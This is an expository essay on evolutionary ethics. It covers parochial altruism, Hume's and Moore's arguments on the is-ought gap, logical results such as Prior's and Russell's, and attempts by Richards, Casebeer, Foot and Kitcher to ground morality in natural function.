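Even if later research showed that selection had made people much more altruistic than Campbell believed, normative biologism would still face a problem, because group selection can spread altruism faster when one group kills off another. In the example with two groups, the altruists' share rose from 50% to 53% while both groups lived in peace. If the first group had killed everyone in the second before they had children, the share would have risen to 76%.

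Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles studied this connection in 2007 using computer simulations of early human groups. They found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders were each unlikely to evolve alone, but could evolve together because groups with both were more willing to fight and more likely to win. Researchers call this combination parochial altruism. It resembles the pairing of amity and enmity that Keith described, but Choi and Bowles used it to explain behaviour, not to justify war.

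It is uncertain whether human genes have this history. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* raises the objection that such theories assume conflict between groups is unusually intense in humans, when it is similar in chimpanzees. If conflict was enough to make humans so cooperative, it is hard to see why it did not do the same for chimpanzees. Campbell had earlier worried that cowards in a victorious group would still leave more children than the brave. He thought a custom of killing defeated men and sparing the women might offset this by giving the surviving fighters more children, and he cited Moses' orders about the Midianites as a possible trace of one. Even with such a custom, he expected selection to produce a good deal of fake bravery.

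Customs can combine kindness within a group with hostility to outsiders, regardless of genes. Turkana norms forbid a herder to raid nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, but encourage him to raid neighbouring peoples. Handley and Mathew report that cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area. Alexander suspected that morality itself may have arisen to unite people against other groups, a reason most people would now call immoral. Campbell worried about individual selfishness for much of his career, but came to think that people might reasonably judge group loyalty and hostility to outsiders the greater threat to human survival.

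Turkana elders know the harm the raids do and sometimes try to negotiate peace. If Handley and Mathew are right, the norms that protect other Turkana and the norms that encourage raids on the Samburu both spread because they helped the Turkana compete. An elder who wants to keep the protective norms and end the raids would then have to consider what happens to the people who get raided, including the Samburu, because selection would have favoured both sets of norms.

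## The step from "is" to "ought"

A Turkana elder could know exactly why two of his people's norms spread, one against robbing each other and one in favour of raiding the Samburu, and still not know which to keep. David Hume and G. E. Moore gave the best-known reasons for thinking that an account of how selection works, which describes what is the case, cannot by itself establish what he ought to do. Hume identified a mistake in inference, and Moore identified one in definition. People often call both "the naturalistic fallacy", a name Moore coined for the mistake in definition.

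### Hume on inference

Hume's remark closes an argument in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) against philosophers who thought reason alone could discover right and wrong. One of them was the English clergyman Samuel Clarke. As *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains, Clarke held that acting on the eternal differences between good and evil is fitting for God and therefore even more fitting for God's creatures. He concluded from the "nature of things" that rational creatures ought to act on these differences.

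Hume replied with cases in which the facts are alike but our moral verdicts differ. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows until it kills the parent tree. Like a child who murders a parent, the sapling destroys what gave it life, yet nobody blames it. Hume answered the objection that the sapling has no will by arguing that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. He then argued that readers who examine a wilful murder from every side will find motives, passions and thoughts, but will not find the vice until they notice their own disapproval.

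In the famous passage that follows, Hume observed that writers on morality reason for a while in the ordinary way, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly start using "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". He thought that paying attention to this step would overturn all the common systems of morality.

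In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu describes two camps of scholars who disagree about how much Hume was claiming. One takes him to say that nobody can get from "is" to "ought", and the other takes him to pose a difficulty that he himself overcomes. Alasdair MacIntyre gave the second camp its best evidence in 1959 by pointing out that Hume seems to derive an "ought" from an "is" himself. For instance, Hume calls fasting, celibacy and the other "monkish virtues" vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them or to other people. Qu replies that this argument includes the moral premise that harmful and disagreeable traits are vices, and that Hume had stated principles very close to this premise just beforehand.

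Qu also thinks Hume meant that facts alone cannot make a moral conclusion even probable, let alone prove it, just as Hume thought nobody could justify assuming that the future will resemble the past. This matters because few people who appeal to evolution claim to have deduced their morals from it. They are more likely to say that if something has lasted, it is probably good.

Hume accepted that virtue and vice are different and that facts about human nature bear on morality. His theory traces moral judgment to feelings, especially sympathy, that he thought nearly everyone shares. But he rejected the idea that virtue is whatever is natural. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "common", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality. If it means "not artificial", neither virtuous nor vicious actions are natural, because people do both by design.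 An official who calls it only natural to hire his nephew may be right in the sense that many people would do the same, but by that measure an unusually honest official would be unnatural.

### Moore on definition

One way to answer Hume would be to argue that "good" means "favoured by selection". We could then infer that something is good from the fact that selection favours it, without a further premise, just as we infer "he is unmarried" from "he is a bachelor". Moore argued that no such definition is correct.

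Moore's argument appears in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and applies to any proposed definition of "good", such as "what we desire to desire". People can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a certain thing, and they understand this question without asking whether they desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore concluded that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different notions, even if everything that falls under one also falls under the other. Philosophers call this the open-question argument because the proposed definition leaves open a question that a correct one would close.

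Moore wanted to prove that "good" is simple and cannot be defined. Shackel (2021) reconstructs his reasoning as a process of elimination, in which "good" must be complex, meaningless or simple, and Moore rejects the first two. The case against normative biologism requires only the weaker claim that "good" does not mean "adaptive", and for this the open-question test is fairly convincing. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs may leave more young of his own. Someone can accept this and still ask whether it is a good thing without misunderstanding the word "good", whereas someone who asks whether a bachelor is married has misunderstood "bachelor".

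In the next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore turned to Spencer, who measured conduct by how far it had evolved. Spencer had written that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, and presented this as an implication of the theory of evolution. Moore replied that Spencer had argued only that such conduct is more evolved and had left out the step from "more evolved" to "better". Moore thought Spencer could have missed this step only because he half took the two for the same thing. He did not accuse Spencer of holding this as a settled doctrine, because he found Spencer's language too loose and knew that Spencer elsewhere made the value of evolved conduct depend on pleasure.

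Moore allowed that people can use evolution in ethics without committing the fallacy. They can judge that evolution has been progress on the whole, though this is already a moral judgment and they cannot infer from it which of evolution's results are improvements. They can treat "more evolved" as a sign of "better" if they first work out what is better and then show that the two go together. They can also use evolutionary theory to learn what is achievable and how to achieve it, much as Campbell's mediational ethics does. Moore thought these uses gave evolution very little importance for ethics.

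Moore's own argument also applied to a definition he gave in the same book, that what a person ought to do is what will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell soon pointed out that people who say we ought to do what produces the most good don't just mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore gave up the definition. So even a biologist who had somehow shown that adaptations are good would need a further premise to conclude anything about what people ought to do.

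### Writing in the missing premise

The official's argument, with its unspoken premise included, is as follows.

1. Selection favoured the tendency to prefer relatives.
2. People ought to keep the tendencies that selection favoured.
3. So people ought to keep preferring their relatives.

The elder's argument has the same form.

1. The custom of having many children has survived for centuries.
2. People ought to follow customs that have survived for centuries.
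3. So the couple ought to have many children.

Both arguments are now valid, but each depends on a moral premise that needs defending and that also applies to other cases. If people ought to keep every tendency that selection favoured, they ought to keep any taste for revenge or hostility to strangers that selection produced. Similarly, a duty to follow every custom that has lasted for centuries would have required the Romans to keep their slaves.

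The elder could narrow his premise to say that people ought to follow old customs that do more good than harm. This is much easier to accept, but people presumably ought to follow new customs that do more good than harm too, so the custom's age is irrelevant. He would have to show that large families do more good than harm, which he could have tried to do without appealing to custom.

He might say instead that his premise is true by definition, because "what we ought to do" means "what our customs require". Moore's test applies here too. The couple know that the custom is old but still ask whether they should follow it, which would be strange if its age already answered the question.

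Or the elder might claim only that survival is evidence that a custom is good. To support this, he would need evidence that good customs last longer than bad ones, and so a way of recognising good customs other than by how long they have lasted. Such evidence may exist.

### Prior's "or"

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that the is-ought gap, as philosophers usually state it, does not exist. Pigden (2025), in his review *Barriers to Entailment*, explains the argument with a sentence much like "Either tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot."

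"Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or stealing is wrong", because any statement entails that either it or something else is true. If the "either...or" sentence counts as a moral sentence, then a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact.

Now suppose it is not a moral sentence. Together with "Tea-drinking is not common in England", it entails that every New Zealander ought to be shot, so a moral conclusion follows from two non-moral premises. Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is". But as Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, the dilemma assumes that every sentence is either moral or non-moral.

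Prior's trick would not help the official. From the fact that selection favoured the preference for kin, he can infer that either selection favoured it or his nephew ought to get the job. But to conclude from this that his nephew ought to get the job, he would need the premise that selection did not favour the preference, which contradicts his first premise.

Logicians have tried to state precisely what is wrong with such inferences. In 1989 Charles Pigden started from the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. If a moral expression appears only in the conclusion, it can be replaced with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. For instance, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot, but it follows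 equally well that either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. The words "ought to be shot" do matter when the either-or sentence is a premise, because changing them there means that the conclusion no longer follows. Pigden's account works only if "ought" is not a logical word like "or" and "not", so he had to deny that the logics which treat it as one are really logics.

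Gerhard Schurz avoided this drawback in 1997. He allowed "ought" to be a logical word and proved that, if it appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, whatever people supposedly ought to do can be replaced with anything else and the argument will still be valid. The fact about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be praised, so such a conclusion gives no guidance about how to treat New Zealanders.

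Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) takes a more general approach. Logicians often interpret "ought" using ideal worlds, possible situations in which everything is as it should be. On this interpretation, people ought to keep their promises if they keep them in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if its truth can change when only the choice of ideal worlds changes. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because its truth doesn't depend on which worlds are ideal.

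1. Suppose that the premises are true and purely descriptive, so that they stay true whichever worlds count as ideal.
2. Suppose also that choosing different ideal worlds would make the conclusion false.
3. With those worlds as the ideal ones, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
4. So the premises do not entail the conclusion.

The proof makes an exception for premises that guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal. The inference from "tea-drinking is common in England" to the either-or sentence falls under this exception, because the premise makes the sentence true whichever worlds are ideal. When the either-or sentence is itself a premise, together with the claim that tea-drinking is not common, its truth depends on what happens to New Zealanders in the ideal worlds, so the premises are not purely descriptive and the proof doesn't apply to them.

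The exception also covers a case closer to biology. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do what nobody can do. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* discusses George Mavrodes's 1964 observation that this principle seems to let us derive a moral conclusion from a fact. On this principle, if selection had made it impossible for people to care about strangers, nobody would have a duty to care about them.

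De Sousa (1980), in *Arguments from Nature*, accepts arguments of this kind but warns that they must show that something is impossible, not just difficult or unlikely, and that few appeals to nature do so. Campbell thought that customs regularly get people past his limit on altruism, so the limit excuses nobody from trying. In some logics of "ought", whatever is unavoidable also ought to happen, but nobody needs advice to do what they cannot help doing.

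The proof does not show that moral claims are mere opinion. Pigden points out that Russell proves several similar results by the same method. For example, nobody can deduce a statement about everything from statements about particular things, or a statement about the future from statements about the past. Nobody concludes from these results that there are no facts about the future, so the result about "ought" is no reason to deny that there are moral facts. De Sousa makes the related point that the failure of arguments from nature does not show that nothing in nature is good or bad.

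### Promises and duels

The American philosopher John Searle tried in 1964 to derive an "ought" without relying on tricks with "or".

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle added that conditions must be normal (Jones must not be acting in a play, for example) and that nothing can override the obligation. He thought no moral premise was missing, because making a promise is by definition placing oneself under an obligation.

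R. M. Hare made the main reply the same year. He argued that this supposed definition includes a moral principle, namely that people who say such words ought to do what they said they would. An anthropologist can describe that principle accurately without accepting it.

Under the code of duelling, a gentleman who receives a proper challenge has an obligation to fight. If Smith challenges Jones, a historian can agree that Jones has an obligation under the code and still deny that he ought to shoot at Smith. To conclude that he ought to, the historian would need the further premise that the code deserves to be obeyed. Searle's example is more convincing because almost everyone already thinks promising is a practice worth keeping.

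Even if Searle were right about promises, his argument would lend little support to normative sociologism. Jones took on his obligation by choosing to promise, whereas the young couple were born into the custom of having large families and never promised to follow it.

### Water and H2O

Another objection, and a serious one, is that Moore did not clearly distinguish a concept from the property it picks out. For most of history, people who knew what "water" meant could have asked whether water was H2O. The question was open, and the answer turned out to be yes. Similarly, "good" and "adaptive" might differ in meaning but refer to the same property.

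The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two main replies. One is Derek Parfit's argument that the idea of water has a gap for science to fill. Water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and scientists discovered that this is H2O. Being good does not mean playing some explanatory role, so the idea of good has no such gap.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would follow if "good" did work like "water". On one imaginary planet, what people call good depends on happiness, and on another it depends on the number of descendants. If "good" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different properties and wouldn't contradict each other. But if one said that a crowded, miserable world was good and the other said it was not, they would seem to disagree.

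Other objections to Moore's argument don't depend on chemistry. William Frankena argued in 1939 that Moore begged the question, since someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will not agree that it is an open question whether pleasure is good. Others point out that a correct definition can be surprising, so initial doubt does not show that a definition is wrong. Moore's defenders answer that doubts about a correct definition eventually go away, whereas people who have thought for years about pleasure and goodness can still argue about whether pleasure is good. The encyclopedia reports no consensus.

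Even if the objection about water succeeded, it would show only that goodness could be identical to fitness, not that it is. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because this explained how the stuff people already recognised as water boils, freezes and reacts. A normative biologist would have to show that fitness likewise explains the goodness of what people already recognise as good. This seems unlikely to succeed, because killing a rival's young can raise fitness and a childless person's kindness to strangers may not.

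The identity would also have to be a premise in the argument. "This glass contains water" follows from "this glass contains H2O" only if we add the discovery that water is H2O. Pigden similarly says that even if a complete set of natural facts fixes the moral facts, the principle connecting them is not a truth of logic. Critics who disagree with Moore about property identities can therefore accept that a factual argument needs a bridge premise to reach a moral conclusion. Their real disagreement with him is over whether anyone can defend such a premise, and some philosophers have looked for one in the natural functions of living things.

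### When evolutionary facts do matter

In *On the inappropriate use of the naturalistic fallacy in evolutionary psychology* (2003), David Sloan Wilson, Eric Dietrich and Anne Clark complained that evolutionary psychologists misuse the charge of committing the naturalistic fallacy. When people worry about the moral implications of a finding, researchers reply that drawing such implications would be a fallacy, and the discussion ends. But the is-ought gap shows only that facts alone cannot establish a moral conclusion. An argument can combine facts with moral premises, as most ordinary moral arguments do.

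Suppose researchers found that step-parents are more likely than other parents to harm the young children in their care, and that selection helps to explain why. This would not make the harm acceptable, but together with the premise that adults ought to protect children, it could give social workers a reason to offer new step-families more help. A critic who dismissed the finding as an instance of the naturalistic fallacy would be discarding useful information. The researchers would also bear some responsibility for how the finding was used, because a mistaken finding could lead social workers to treat innocent people as suspects.

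De Sousa gives a less disputed example. If there is a vaccine for a disease and it has no harmful side effects, it takes only a minimal moral assumption to conclude that people ought to use it. This assumption usually goes unstated because hardly anyone doubts it. The official's assumption also goes unstated, but many people would reject it if he stated it.

### A world that never changes

The elder's full argument needs two bridge premises, one linking the past to the present and one linking facts to duties.

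1. Large families helped the village in the past.
2. The conditions that made them helpful have not changed.
3. So large families will help the village now.
4. People ought to do what helps the village.
5. So the couple ought to have a large family.

Campbell's past-worlds premise is a reason to doubt that conditions have stayed the same. Because of the is-ought gap, the elder also needs the claim that people ought to do what helps the village. An imaginary valley where nothing relevant ever changes shows that these are separate problems. Its climate, harvests, diseases, tools and neighbours have been the same for ten thousand years and will stay the same, so every adaptation still fits the conditions in which selection produced it.

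Suppose the valley has a custom of sending its oldest villagers out into the snow in bad winters, so that there is enough food for the children. The village has always recovered, while others that tried to feed everyone died out, so nobody can object that the custom is obsolete. But an old woman whose turn has come can still ask whether it is right. Telling her that the custom has worked for ten thousand years would not answer her, because she already knows that. She might even decide that it is right because the children would otherwise starve, but then her reason would be the children's lives and not the custom's record.

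The same goes for an inherited trait. If parents in the valley tend to neglect sickly babies, and this still raises the number of children who grow up, the tendency is as well adapted as a trait can be. Whether parents should resist it remains an open question.

The valley raises a different problem for anyone who takes the direction of evolution as a guide. De Sousa points out that a well-adapted species has no need to change, and that without change there is no evolution. If having finished adapting made humans superior, it would make cockroaches superior too, since they finished long before us. Moore had argued in *Naturalistic Ethics* that evolution from lower to higher forms is only a "temporary historical process", which happened because conditions favoured it. Under other conditions, the same laws of natural selection would have led to decline. If the valley's people stopped evolving,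 they would have no trend to follow, but they would still have to decide how to treat their old people.

Suppose instead that someone proved people ought to do whatever helps their village, but the world was changing as fast as it is today. The elder would then have his moral premise, but he would still have to find out whether large families help now that most children survive and land is short. The past-worlds premise therefore shows that evolution's products are not sound practical advice just because evolution produced them. The is-ought gap, which remains even in the valley, means that evolution cannot supply ultimate ends by itself.

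### Campbell's reply

Campbell's answer to the gap is that no other ethical theory can prove its ultimate ends either. Even Moore held that nobody can prove the most basic claims about what is good in itself, and he called attempts to argue for them from other claims a sign of "confusion". De Sousa adds that people who want to rise above nature are no better placed than those who want to follow it, since both need some principle for choosing among human desires and have trouble justifying it.

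So the lack of a proof is not a special defect of evolutionary ethics. But the reply works only for people who, like Campbell, openly assume their ends. A normative biologist claims that evolution shows what the ends are. If he says instead that he just assumes fitness is good, he has given up that claim, and his assumption has to compete with everyone else's.

Two unproved assumptions need not be equally believable, because people can examine what each implies. Someone who assumes that suffering is bad must face hard cases, such as painful treatment that saves a life. But if whatever leaves the most descendants is best, we must approve of a conqueror who kills the men of a neighbouring people and fathers hundreds of children by the women. Most people would give up that assumption before they approved of the conqueror, and they could do so without proving another theory.

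Campbell chose human survival "under humane conditions" as his goal. A people can survive under inhumane conditions, as the villagers in the valley do whenever they send someone out into the snow. He added the qualification because he cared about how people live as well as whether they survive, and he did not claim to have derived it from evolution.

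## Attempts to find moral standards in natural function

Campbell assumed his ultimate goal without trying to prove it. Several philosophers have hoped to do better by looking for the bridge premise between evolution and morality in what people, their organs or their moral rules are for. They start from judgments like a doctor's that a heart is defective, which evaluates the heart but also seems to report a biological fact.

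### Creatures made for the common good

In 1986 the historian and philosopher of science Robert Richards argued that because evolution had made human beings seek the good of their community, they ought to seek it. He restated the argument later that year in *Justification Through Biological Faith*, a reply to five critics. He asked readers to grant, for the sake of argument, that kin and group selection had led people to care about their community's welfare, to help those in distress even to their own disadvantage, and to approve of others who do the same. Richards did not try to prove this biological claim, which Campbell would have disputed.

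Richards's first argument treats morality as a kind of reasoning. People have evolved to follow logical rules, such as inferring "B" from "If A, then B" and "A". Richards supposed that they have also evolved to follow a practical rule, inferring "I ought to do it" from "This would benefit the community". On this view, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes that he ought to try to save her has made a valid inference, with no premise missing.

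This turns the bridge premise into a rule of inference, but the rule still needs a defence. Richards cited a study of scientists with no training in logic, in which 11% failed to recognise the rule about A and B as valid. Almost 60% failed to recognise the equally valid rule that "If A, then B" and "not B" together imply "not A". He used these figures to show that even a natural propensity needs training, but they also show that a rule can be valid even if most people are not disposed to accept it. Likewise, a rule that took people from "He is a stranger" to "I ought to distrust him" would not become valid because it was innate.

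For readers who dispute the practical rule, Richards had a second argument.

1. Evolution has made human beings fundamentally moral creatures, who act for the good of the community.
2. Whatever is fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act accordingly.
3. So human beings ought to act for the good of the community.

Critics have asked whether "ought" here means more than "can be expected to". Thunder ought to follow a flash of lightning, and if it doesn't, we are surprised, but we don't think anyone has done wrong. A biologist who expects people to rescue drowning children may likewise be surprised when a bystander walks away. If nine bystanders in ten walked away, she would have to change her prediction, but most of us would still think that the bystanders ought to rescue the child.

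The first premise is also doubtful. The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth objected, as Thomas Henry Huxley had, that evolution produced murderous impulses too. Richards replied that different selection pressures had produced them, so his explanation of moral behaviour does not also explain murder. That is a fair answer about explanation, but someone who feels both impulses cannot learn which to follow from their separate histories. Richards added that people are moral by nature only in the sense that they have the capacity to act morally, just as Aristotle could call human beings rational even though they make mistakes. But people also have a capacity for cruelty, so having a capacity does not show that one ought to use it.

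Even if the argument worked, it would give little guidance. Richards thought that evolution supplies the urge to help the community, while culture supplies ideas about who belongs to it and what helps it. Because he judged people by their motives, he could regard an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for his people's sake as a good man who was mistaken about the effects. This may be the right view of the priest. But in the unchanging valley, sending the oldest villagers into the snow does save the children, so nobody is mistaken about the effects. Richards could approve of the villagers' motives without settling whether the old woman ought to go.

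He doubted that reason could do better on its own. We may recognize through reason that the beggar at the door is a person like ourselves who needs help, but in his view we give money only if that thought rouses our social instincts. This is a claim about what motivates people, and a man who feels nothing for the beggar may still have a duty to help. Michael Ruse, who thinks that morality has no justification at all, wrote in The New Atlantis in 2017 that he still rejected the approach Richards defends but no longer thought it silly.

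### Functions and malfunctions

A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them because they pumped, so pumping is their function. This explains why a quiet heart can be healthy while a noisy one that pumps badly is defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* uses a defective heart valve to explain why such standards attract moral philosophers. The valve seems to fall short of a standard that depends on how the organism lives, not on anyone's opinion.

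William Casebeer built an ethics on this idea in his book *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003). Like Aristotle, he held that people flourish when they function well, but he looked to natural selection to identify their functions. On his account, a claim about how to live can be true or false in the same way as a claim about a heart.

Casebeer counted only functions that a trait has had in its recent evolutionary history. He took this "modern history" approach from philosophers of biology, including Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) sets out Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition. Slightly simplified, the definition is that the function of a trait is to do F if the trait meets three conditions.

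- The trait belongs to a family of copies, such as human hearts, that are parts of living things.
- Present copies exist partly because earlier copies succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of the organisms that had them.
- Selection favoured those earlier copies because they did F.

The restriction to recent selection deals with traits whose use has changed and traits that are no longer useful. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and the organs some eels use to stun their prey may have begun as a way to sense it. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example of an adaptation that no longer raises fitness, because people no longer need to digest cellulose. On the modern history view, the appendix has lost that function.

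This partly answers the past-worlds premise, because a defender of Casebeer can agree that an inclination that was advantageous only in the Stone Age has no authority now. But even recent selection happened in the past. Paul Griffiths, who defended a similar view, counted selection as recent if it fell within the time a useless trait would take to start decaying, given the mutation rate and population size. For a human trait, that could easily be many centuries, so the taste for sugar might keep its function long after it had begun to make people ill.

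Schwartz raised a different difficulty. A useful trait may have had no recent selection in its favour, either because it did not vary or because selection was acting on something else. For example, birds with feathers that are bad for flying might die of cold as chicks, before they ever try to fly. In a real case, researchers bred mice without the gene Syk to study its role in the immune system, and most of the mice died around birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop. If functions depend on recent selection for a particular effect, biologists can hardly be sure that hearts are for pumping. Schwartz proposed instead that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past, and that effect has recently helped organisms with the trait survive and reproduce.

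His proposal would suit Casebeer better, because it asks directly whether the trait is still useful. But "useful" here still means useful for survival and reproduction, and it is hard to see why a trait that isn't useful in that way should count as a moral failure. A blind man has done nothing wrong because his eyes malfunction, and a male lion may be functioning perfectly when it kills a rival's cubs.

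The most promising case for Casebeer is a cruel man who feels no sympathy for anyone. If sympathy is an adaptation, his cruelty may come from a malfunction, so the malfunction and the moral failure seem to coincide. However, some researchers have proposed that psychopathy is itself an adaptation, which benefits psychopaths as long as most other people are trusting. If they are right, the man is functioning as selection shaped him to, and his cruelty is just as bad. Finding a malfunction may even count in his favour, since people often blame someone less when they learn that an illness caused his behaviour.

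Casebeer could answer that moral failure concerns the functioning of a whole person, who needs other people's company and cooperation. In his 2003 review, also titled *Natural Ethical Facts*, Neil Levy gives two reasons why this is not enough. First, functions conflict. If selection has favoured sociability, it has probably also favoured people's ability to notice when betrayal would benefit them, and a habit of exaggerating their own reliability. Second, nobody can cooperate with everyone, so a person might flourish in a close-knit group that enslaves its neighbours. Levy accepted that the modern history view avoids some of the worst results of older evolutionary ethics, but he complained that Casebeer gave few examples of human functions and never showed how to identify them from recent selection. Without that detail, Casebeer cannot count sociability as a function and exclude betrayal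 unless he already knows which of them is good.

### Good of its kind

Philippa Foot also compared moral failings to biological defects, but she did not measure living things by their fitness. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she relied on Michael Thompson's analysis of field-guide sentences such as "Bobcats breed in the spring". This sentence describes how bobcats live. As Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, it is not a statistic about most bobcats, and it can be true even if some don't breed in the spring. Thompson thought we may infer from it that those bobcats have something wrong with them.

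Foot added that the feature has to play a part in the life of the species. A peacock's tail attracts mates, so a peacock with a dull tail is defective. She thought the blue patch on a blue tit's head played no such part, so a blue tit could lack it without being defective. But three years earlier, biologists had found that the patch reflects ultraviolet light, which blue tits can see, and that females prefer the males whose patches reflect it most.

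She then applied the same kind of judgment to the human will. Human beings can do little alone, so they need to be able to rely on one another's promises, as oaks need deep roots. A man who breaks his word whenever it suits him therefore has a defective will, just as an oak can have defective roots. Keeping a promise may not benefit the person who keeps it. Foot's colleague Peter Geach compared the virtues to the stings of bees, which bees need even though a bee may die from using hers.

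For Foot, a trait's function is the part it plays in the lives of individuals now, whatever the reason selection favoured it. The past-worlds premise is therefore not an objection to her theory. Her theory does not help the elder either, because she denied that people who choose to have no children choose badly. She thought the human good differed from the good of a plant or an animal.

William FitzPatrick had already argued in 2000 that biology does not support functions of this kind. Traits exist because they helped to spread genes, and some of them harm the animal. A Pacific salmon wears out its body swimming to its spawning ground and dies there. Foot could reply that spawning is part of a salmon's life, so a salmon that dies this way has lived as a salmon should. But killing cubs is part of a male lion's life in the same sense, and by that reasoning a lion that spared them would be defective.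 If some unpleasant human tendency turned out to have a similar role, she would have to call it good or explain why human beings are different.

In 2006, Joseph Millum argued that judgments like Foot's about living things must rest on an evolutionary account of function. But on such an account, good functioning is unlikely to coincide with virtue, since natural selection probably did not make people as virtuous as they could be.

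Moosavi treats objections of this kind as a dilemma about two premises that Foot needs.

1. The standards of natural goodness are part of nature.
2. Moral standards are the standards of natural goodness for human beings.
3. So moral standards are part of nature.

If biologists identify natural goodness by looking for adaptations, the first premise is safe but the second is doubtful. Critics have cited research suggesting that selection favoured infanticide, rape or hostility to outsiders in some circumstances. Other scientists dispute much of this research, but Foot's defenders cannot rely on that, because few people think justice would stop being a virtue if the research were correct. If philosophers instead identify natural goodness by asking what a good person would do, the second premise is safe, but they have given no reason to believe the first.

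Two of Foot's defenders, Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright, reply that evolutionary science is the wrong place to look for the human good. Lott argues that human beings characteristically live by acting on reasons, so knowing how to live well involves knowing which reasons are good. That knowledge comes from practical wisdom, not from evolutionary psychology. This explains why infanticide would remain wrong even if it were adaptive. But Moosavi points out that standards of good reasoning are no more obviously part of nature than moral standards are.

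The appeal to reason also weakens the comparison with animals. John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power of reason. Wolves need to hunt in packs, and an ordinary wolf that eats the meat without joining the hunt is defective by Foot's standard. The rational wolf can accept this and still ask why *he* should join in. If there is a good answer, such as that taking the meat would be unfair to the others, then his reason for joining is the unfairness.

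Moosavi's own defence of Foot, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, draws on biologists who study how organisms maintain themselves. She appeals to the organisational account of function, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organism that in turn maintains it. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the tissues, which keep the heart going. Foot's ethics can then rest on functions that concern the living organism rather than the success of its ancestors' genes. Eckert (2025) similarly combines Foot's ethics with Denis Walsh's philosophy of biology and with a metaphysics in which living things have powers that come from their form. He argues that Walsh's work removes some of the standard objections.

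These defences have some force against FitzPatrick because they give reasons to think that organisms have ends of their own. They give less reason to think that virtue serves those ends. A slave owner's heart, appetite and memory may maintain him very well, and his slaves may too. To call him defective, Foot has to say that human beings, including slaves, need justice from one another. This claim is reasonable, but the official and the elder could not use it to defend what selection has produced, because Foot does not infer that something is good from the fact that selection produced it.

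### What ethics was for

Philip Kitcher had criticised Edward O. Wilson for trying to draw moral principles from biology. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher gave evolution and history a larger role by asking what ethics was for when people first developed it.

Kitcher started from human ancestors who lived in small groups, much as chimpanzees do. They cared about one another enough to live together, but their care was unreliable. One would take food that another wanted, or abandon an ally, and the group would spend hours making peace. Kitcher called these altruism failures. Human beings later became able to give themselves orders and obey them, and with language they could discuss which orders everyone should follow. According to Kitcher, the original function of ethics was to remedy the altruism failures that caused trouble within the group.

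He dated this to at least 50,000 years ago and admitted that the estimate was speculative. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) note that this would mean ethics arrived very late in human culture. They also find the beginnings he describes remarkably civilised, since he thought the first discussions probably took place "on terms of rough equality". Little direct evidence of such early conversations could survive.

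If the history is right, it suggests a standard that Sumner lacked, namely that an ethical code improves when it gets better at remedying altruism failures. Georgia's slave owners ignored what the enslaved people wanted, and abolition remedied that. Kitcher can therefore say that the reformer of 1850 was ahead of her neighbours rather than mistaken about what her society's customs required.

But it is unclear why the original function of ethics should bind anyone now. People who turn a church into a library have not made a mistake about the building. Besides, Kitcher describes the original function as keeping the peace inside a small band. A raid on a distant people causes no quarrel at home, so a code that permits raids might serve that function very well. Kitcher welcomed the later extension of ethics to outsiders, but the original function does not by itself require it.

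In *The Function of Morality*, Smyth questions whether morality's origin reveals its function. Many philosophers, including Kitcher, think that morality serves to reduce conflict so that people can flourish together. Smyth sets aside the possible objection that "morality" covers too many different things to have a single function. Applying the past-worlds premise to ethics, he argues that modern societies differ so much from the groups in which morality supposedly arose that its function then is weak evidence of its function today.

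Kitcher's best answer is that the problem has not gone away. People still depend on one another and still disregard one another's wishes, on a far larger scale than before. He thought they had to work out the solution by discussing how to live together, taking everyone's wishes into account, and could not simply find it in history. This is a sensible reply, but it bases moral authority on the present problem instead of the original function. A town whose officials favour their relatives has a reason to stop them because the favouritism wrongs or angers other residents, and it would have that reason even if ethics had begun as a way of pleasing the gods.

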